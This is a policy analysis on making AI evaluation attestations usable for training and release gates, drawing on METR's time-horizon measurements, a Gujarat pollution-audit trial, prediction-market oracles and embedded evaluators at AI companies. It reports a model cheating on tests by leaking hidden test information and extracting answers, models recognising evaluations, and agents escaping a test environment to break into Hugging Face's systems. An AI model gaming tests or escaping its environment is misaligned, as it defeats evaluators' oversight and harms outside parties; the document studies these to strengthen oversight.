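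A certificate for the weights covers only part of what a customer uses. A company can give the same weights new instructions, connect them to the internet or remove a filter that screens their answers. If those components run outside the enclave, such changes can make the system more dangerous while the signed hash still matches the weights.

### One model and three estimates

Even a perfect signature on every evaluation would leave much unsettled. One example is the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran in June (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving models software tasks that people have also done.

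GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

In an invented example, a model tries five long tasks, solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so this choice can change the estimate substantially, especially when the suite has few long tasks.

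METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose condition (b) sets its capability threshold at 40 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol is the checkpoint. The rule's drafters must decide whether the gate uses only the estimate or the whole range of plausible values.

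| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (95% interval) | Gate that opens if the estimate is below 40 hours | Gate that opens if the whole interval is below 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Opens | Stays shut, barely |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Stays shut | Stays shut |

The top-right result depends on how METR rounded the number 40 and whether the rule requires "below" or "at most". A more permissive gate, which shuts only if the whole interval is above 40 hours, would open for the first two treatments. METR could truthfully sign any row of the table, with the correct hash and date, and the chip that checked the signature could not detect that another row gave the opposite answer.

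Neither counting cheating as success nor counting it as failure is clearly right. A model that extracts the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting this as success may overstate its ability and cause a false alarm. But the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, in which case counting this as failure may produce a false pass. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A rule's treatment of cheating could therefore decide the result for one company's model and hardly affect another's.

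The test also could not reliably measure performance at the threshold. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, and METR regards estimates above that length as unreliable. A regulator who wants a 40-hour limit would first need a test with many tasks of about that length.

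The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours could then correspond to anything from about 9 to 46 hours. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data may therefore be good evidence of a trend but poor evidence of whether one model is above or below a threshold, which is what a gate depends on.

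Equal ratios between time horizons do not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading a horizon together with diagnostic plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, which a chip that receives only a single signed number cannot do.

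Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon tests are a poor guide to real work, because they favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in practice. If Naam is right, a gate based on time horizons would produce mostly false alarms and few false passes. But this applies to the average task, and a specialised capability such as hacking could still exceed what a general measure suggests.

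### Why results change with the conditions of the test

An enclave can hide the questions from the developer, but it has to show them to the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. The International Network asks evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about the evaluation, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when the models believe nobody is watching. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

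An evaluation's result also depends on how much effort the model is allowed. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Letting it reason for longer usually helps too. Ansari gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 operations of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts when the model is in use. A developer using the second design would easily satisfy condition (a), so catching the capability would depend on condition (b).

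Evaluators can raise a model's score by improving the instructions they give it, which is legitimate if the aim is to find out the most it can do. The International Network warns against adjusting the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score, because the result may not carry over to new questions. It suggests setting aside 20 to 30% of the questions and not looking at them until the final test. Access to tools can also affect the score. A model with internet access may be able to carry out a task that it could otherwise only describe, or it may look up the benchmark's answers.

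Safeguards can make a capable model look harmless. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with its safeguards off. Testing the final version measures what an ordinary customer can obtain, while testing the railfree version comes closer to measuring what someone could do after stealing the weights. Later fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also remove safeguards built into the model, although Ansari points out that controls on the provider's platform may survive it.

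### What an evaluation attestation has to state

The example rule requires only a hash, a result and a date. The evaluator would have to sign at least eight entries to make the result usable at a gate.

| Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash, and who computed it | The developer presents a result for a weaker or compressed model |
| Tools, instructions and safeguards | A restricted version passes and an unrestricted one goes into use |
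| Hash and version of the test | The regulator compares a score from one test with a threshold meant for another |
| Effort: attempts, reasoning budget and working days | A hurried test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Scoring rule, including cheating and unreadable answers | The evaluator picks the most convenient result afterwards |
| Uncertainty, and the range the test can measure | The gate treats a rough guess as a precise number |
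| Questions not assessed | The relying party mistakes an untested danger for an absent one |
| Events that void the attestation | A pass remains in force after the model has changed |

METR, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's remote interface, so it could not have computed the hash in the first entry itself.

The test version matters because evaluators replace their tests. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A 40-hour threshold written for the old suite might not mean the same thing on the new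 one.

The issuer could require evaluators to publish hashes of the scoring rule and the questions before the test begins, to prevent them from choosing the rule after seeing the answers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends withholding dangerous material and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them, while giving more detail to trusted bodies such as governments. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which a regulator can use when deciding which evaluators to name in the governance rule, although a chip cannot use that information.

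Training is so fast that it is difficult to give evaluators time for an adequate effort. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days, or six calendar days, to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The example cluster uses up a full licence in about six days. In 20 business days, or four weeks, it would perform 9.7×10^25 operations, almost all that condition (a) allows.

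The developer would therefore have to pause training during a thorough evaluation, or the evaluator would be reporting on a model that was long out of date. A more practical rule would require a short automated test for every licence and a full evaluation, with training paused, at one or two fixed points in the run and again before release. The 14-day limit in condition (c) also needs to change for the full evaluation, because the earliest tests in a four-week assessment would be too old by the time the evaluator signed.

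### Condition (b), rewritten

For a licence to continue training, the condition could read as follows.

(b) The named evaluator has signed a statement containing all eight entries about the checkpoint from which training will continue, and:

- the hardware that trained the checkpoint has signed a receipt that links its hash to this run;
- the evaluator used the test, tools, scoring rule and minimum effort named in this rule, with safeguards switched off;
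- the threshold lies within the range that the test can measure reliably;
- the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold, both when cheating counts as failure and when the evaluator discards it;
- the evaluator has assessed every question that this rule marks as compulsory;
- no voiding event has occurred, and the new licence ends no more than 2×10^25 operations after the tested checkpoint.

The last point departs from Baxi's rule that any change to the weights voids a certificate. That rule suits a finished model, but it would void a training licence at the next training step. The threshold also has to be low enough to allow for what the model may learn from another 2×10^25 operations. The certificate would also become void if the test questions leaked, if someone stole the evaluator's key or if the test turned out to be faulty.

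A rule for release needs a different list of events that would void the pass: fine-tuning, new tools, weaker safeguards, or a larger reasoning budget than the evaluator tested. Until attested answering is available, the developer would usually have to report these events.

GPT-5.6 Sol would not pass the rewritten condition with a limit of 40 hours, because the interval reaches the limit even under the most favourable treatment of cheating, and the limit lies outside the test's reliable range. The condition does not include the even more cautious treatment of counting every cheat as a success, because a bug in the test could then block a fairly weak model.

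### Numeric thresholds and expert judgement

A numeric threshold has the advantage of being known in advance. It applies equally to every developer, an official cannot quietly relax it for a favoured company, and a chip can enforce it without human input. But because developers also know the threshold, they can train their models to do badly on that kind of test. The threshold also does not cover dangers that its designers did not think of.

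Experts can weigh several kinds of evidence and ask why a result looks strange, which makes their judgement harder to game. METR had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but still judged that the model's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion was reasonable, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs sharply from it, which is the kind of model a safety gate is most needed to catch. METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended on there being no "risk-critical changes" to the model's design or training incentives, a fact the developer is best placed to attest to.

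Judgement is harder to automate, and experts may read the same evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports on a METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. A numerical threshold such as 2 times would not have settled the question, because the interval extends well to either side of it.

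The two approaches also differ less than they seem to. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A score on such a task is a count of expert opinions, so a threshold would automate only the final comparison, and people would still have to judge the work.

A gate can use both numbers and judgements, because a chip can check a signed judgement like any other signed value. Numbers could decide the clear cases. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the upper end is about a seventh of a 40-hour limit, so a panel would probably add little on that capability. Where the interval includes the threshold, or the answer depends on how cheating is treated, the gate would stay shut until a named panel had examined the transcripts and signed its reasons.

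The rule would also have to specify whether the panel can approve a model or only object to it. If the panel can only object, nobody gains by pressing it to approve a dangerous model, but a model like GPT-5.6 Sol stays blocked until someone builds a better test, even if every expert considers it safe. If the panel can approve, the developer has a reason to influence it. A panel with the power to approve seems acceptable for a further training licence if the licence is small and the next test is soon. The case for a panel that can only object is much stronger for the release of weights, because nobody can recall them.

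## Field experiments and records from auditing and blockchain oracles

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can influence the result without offering a bribe, because a lenient evaluator is more likely to get the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

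### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

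The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
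- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For dust in chimney gas, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

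The reforms cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors at the reformed plants still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where only 14% of the repeat readings fell. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported violations more often at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the new scheme.

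Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

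The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely to follow.

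The trial cannot show which change did the most good, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reform group then rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that pay for accuracy had an effect of its own, but the trial had no randomly chosen group that kept the other reforms without it.

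Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If only repeat measurements were added, auditors could still attract clients through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The trial's 80% figure is therefore not evidence that an AI scheme would work if it copied only one part, such as central payment.

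The reforms also did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit, which was roughly 30% in a given year even though the official penalty was closure. Some of these plants had shut down or claimed that the rule did not cover them. But the data also suggest that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. A gate that stays shut without an attestation would prevent plants from benefiting this way, if somebody enforces it.

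By a tentative estimate, the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software picks the auditor so that no official can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then. This gap matters because the trial lasted only two years and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

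### Auditors and rating agencies in finance

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, is the familiar example of a conflicted auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed. However, one scandal cannot show how often client payment distorts audits, and Andersen's consulting work gave it more to lose than it would have had from ordinary audit fees alone.

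Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit ratings that measure the problem more directly. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that assessed securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned payment at random, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain part of the results. Both results are in the same direction as those of the Gujarat trial, which studied a very different industry.

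After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule that would have required companies to change auditors periodically, but it did not pass.

The Gujarat data offer some evidence, which the researchers call tentative, that outside inspection can help even when the client still pays. When the colleges began to repeat measurements at plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently undergone such a check became more accurate at those plants. A plausible explanation is that the firms realised somebody might check their work there too.

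Reputation could in principle also keep reporting reliable, especially in a market with few firms, where each has a valuable name to protect. Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, even very concentrated markets did not produce reliable reporting without regulatory oversight. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on the reputations of a small group of AI evaluators.

### How an optimistic oracle settles a claim

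Blockchain oracles have left a public record of what happens when money depends on attesters' answers. In a common design for oracles that supply prices, several servers fetch the price independently, sometimes from different sources, and discard outliers before combining the rest. Allen and colleagues explain that this protects against a dishonest minority of servers, for example fewer than a third. The design suits numbers that many sources publish.

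Prediction markets often need an answer that no price feed can supply. Traders on Polymarket, a leading one, buy "Yes" or "No" tokens on questions about future events. A winning token pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so somebody has to tell the contract what happened. Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle from a project called UMA, which accepts a claim unless someone disputes it:

1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond.
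2. A challenge window opens. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), it lasts between two hours and two days.
3. If nobody disputes the answer, it becomes final.
4. If somebody does, the dispute can go to a vote of people who have staked UMA's own token. They first submit hidden votes and later reveal them, and the process takes two to four days. Those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their stake.

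Disputes are rare but can involve large sums. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes in 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading volume of disputed events at about $972 million. Most disputes concern timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes, and 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning the proposer had answered before the market's rules allowed.

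A false claim becomes final, with no trace of the error, if nobody notices it or if nobody thinks a dispute is worth the cost. A dispute rate of 1% therefore does not mean that the other 99% of answers were right.

The questions can also change. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators added to their rules. In 83% of the cases he could match to a request, the clarification came after the oracle had received the question but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifying a vague rule is sensible, but it can also decide who wins. An AI attestation should therefore identify both the version of the rule it was written for and the version of the test.

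### Two contested votes

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "Yes" although the two countries had not agreed to a deal, and someone else disputed it. The token holders then voted for "Yes". Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the market's estimate of the chance of a deal rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March.

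Many users suspected that a single large holder of UMA tokens had swung the vote. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too early and promised clearer rules, but it denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds. The wrong answer stood, and those who had bet on "No" lost their money.

Manipulating such a vote could be profitable. At a price of 9 cents, $9,000 buys 100,000 "Yes" tokens, ignoring the purchase's effect on the price. If the vote then falsely resolves to "Yes", they are worth $100,000. The bond for proposing an answer was only $750. Nobody has proved that the Ukraine market was manipulated this way, but voters could hold positions in the markets they judged.

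A few people could also control the result. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that five wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. UMA relies partly on the idea that large holders would not corrupt the oracle because their own tokens would lose value. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker can gain in a particular market and does not compensate the people cheated. A fall in the token's price would also make the next attack cheaper.

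The second case was a market, with over $200 million in trading, on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, with no tie. Everyone could see the photographs, but traders disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. The vote went to "No", and losing traders complained that a few large holders had decided a subjective question. UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation.

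An AI rule that refers to "dramatic acceleration" or a "dangerous capability" is open to the same kind of dispute, and more voters or larger stakes would not clarify those terms. A named panel that had to give reasons would at least produce an interpretation that could be used in the next case.

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the voters by giving five models web search and asking them to settle 259 disputed markets. The best model agreed with UMA's final answer in 90% of cases. This shows that models can predict what the voters will decide, but the voters can be wrong, as they were in the Ukraine market. The result also gives only limited support for using an AI to judge safety tests, because the evidence in these disputes was public.

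Liu and colleagues propose a further level of review. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of anyone who voted for the false answer and use the money to compensate traders. The scheme would accept a disputed market only if swinging the vote required at least as much stake as an attacker could gain. In a simulation with past Polymarket data, 99% of the markets it accepted needed no more than about $120 in rewards for voters. Using the same method to evaluate a frontier model would cost far more, because the evaluation takes weeks of expert work. The design also still depends on a trusted reviewer, which the voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

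### How much of this applies to AI

A second evaluator could test exactly the same model as the first, because a stored checkpoint with a given hash does not change. That part of the job would be easier than it was for Gujarat's engineering colleges, since a plant's smoke changes from day to day. Getting access would be harder, because the colleges could visit a plant unannounced, while evaluators can usually reach an unreleased model only if the developer lets them into its systems.

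Repeating a test would expose an evaluator who had invented results or skipped questions, which was the main problem in Gujarat. It would help little if the test fails to bring out a dangerous capability, because the second evaluator would miss the capability too. Pollution audits hardly have this problem, since a standard procedure defines what counts as a pollutant reading.

The Gujarat researchers also had far more data. They could analyse 13,170 readings from audit reports, enough to compare auditors and notice the suspicious cluster just below the limit. Suppose five AI evaluators together test ten models a year, and a random 20% of the tests are repeated. With two repeats a year, each evaluator would be checked once every two and a half years on average. Paying evaluators for accuracy would have little effect with so few checks. A scheme for AI would have to repeat most evaluations,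 or at least a sample of questions from every one.

The oracle record applies less well to AI governance, and mostly as a warning. The Ukraine vote went wrong even though the relevant news was public. A frontier model's transcripts and weights are often private, so an outsider who suspects a false pass may have no evidence to support a dispute. If a gate accepted an evaluator's claim unless someone objected, its dispute rate could be as low as Polymarket's just because nobody else could see the evidence. Polymarket could also have refunded its users, but nobody can recall published weights.

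### A common fund for AI assessors

Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

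The proposal adopts central payment from the Gujarat package and does not let the company choose its assessor. It does not require random assignment, routine repeat tests or pay for accuracy. A common fund also cannot by itself remove some conflicts of interest, such as when assessors own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Koivula and Tlaie recognise these conflicts and call for independence rules and a protected way to report interference.

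One objection to adding random assignment is that too few organisations can test frontier models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. In AI, a draw for a specialised subject such as biological weapons might include only two or three organisations, and one of those might be busy or have a conflict of interest.

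But drawing evaluators at random can be useful even when there are only three to choose from. Suppose the three would wrongly pass a dangerous model in 10%, 20% and 45% of cases, and their errors are independent.

| Who chooses | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| The developer picks the most lenient evaluator | 45% |
| A random draw picks one | 25% |
| The fund picks the most accurate | 10% |
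| A random draw picks two, and both must sign | 5% |

Drawing the evaluator at random almost halves the risk compared with letting the developer choose, and evaluators no longer get more work by being lenient. If the fund knows which evaluator is most accurate, it can reduce the risk further by choosing that one. However, it can know this only from repeat tests, and its discretion gives companies a reason to lobby it. Random assignment therefore makes most sense among evaluators who have already passed a competence test. If only one candidate is qualified, the fund should appoint it.

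A small pool of evaluators is a bigger problem for the other parts of the Gujarat package. A fund that depends on three evaluators cannot easily expel one for a false report. If the same three also repeat one another's tests, each has a reason to go easy on the others. Gujarat avoided this by assigning the repeat tests to colleges that did not compete for the audits, and government institutes could do this for AI. Frequent rotation would be expensive because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where such costs are high.

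Reliable funding may also ease the shortage, since few people will build an evaluation organisation that depends on one company's goodwill or on unpredictable donations. But the fund would still depend on the companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, and companies that dislike the assessments can stop paying unless a law makes the contributions compulsory. The companies could also put pressure on the fund together, even though central payment stops any one of them from rewarding a lenient assessor. The plants in Gujarat had no such option, because the regulator required the audit and set the fee.

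## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months at a time. The companies chose their own evaluators and negotiated what the evaluators could see and publish, so the practice lacks most of what made Gujarat's reformed audits reliable. But it gives outsiders access to training data, unreleased models and staff, which they cannot get by testing a finished model remotely.

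### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In November, OpenAI cited an investigation of the incident as part of its earlier work with outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

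Investigating a known failure is in some ways easier than attesting at a gate, because the investigators know roughly what happened and when. But they arrive too late to prevent it and can examine only failures that somebody has noticed. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. METR's report covered only one incident.

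On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to take in "embedded" evaluators with employee-level access and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

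### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify this.

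METR writes and publishes its own analyses of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. To prevent leaks, the six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material, so few colleagues can check the evaluators' work.

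Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, with METR in the third. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it found nothing, has not finished or did not get approval. A gate that opened unless such an evaluator objected would therefore be unsafe.

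Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A regulator decides which examiners to send and can act on what they find, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including saved checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms at length.

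| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
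| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the closest to an attestation. Apollo will assess the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is hard to establish for the same reason as a developer's claim to have trained nothing else, because Apollo would need complete records. Apollo can also vouch only for the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to open to it. A gate that relied on Apollo's statement would have to cover the same models and periods.

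METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect the decision to release a model. None of the other work covers that decision directly.

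### Apollo's rule on staff conversations

Apollo can publish a finding that came from a conversation with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor for suspicious behaviour was off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If its access does not cover those weeks, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, Apollo can publish it and attribute the confirmation to the company. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but cannot repeat what the engineer said. Readers would then know that something remains unconfirmed, but not whether OpenAI was hiding a failure or the engineer was wrong.

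The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But whenever Apollo cannot find independent evidence, the rule relies on OpenAI to attest to a finding about its own conduct. Apollo's right to report a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI, and would put more if Apollo could also say what the question was about.

OpenAI also has some control over who talks to Apollo. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators may speak to approved employees, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would probably find out about an employee who tried to report a problem discreetly. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, proposed routine visits by many employees so that a whistleblower would not stand out.

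OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold evidence or request redactions simply because the material was unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because evidence can be both confidential and unfavourable. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

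Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say the November terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

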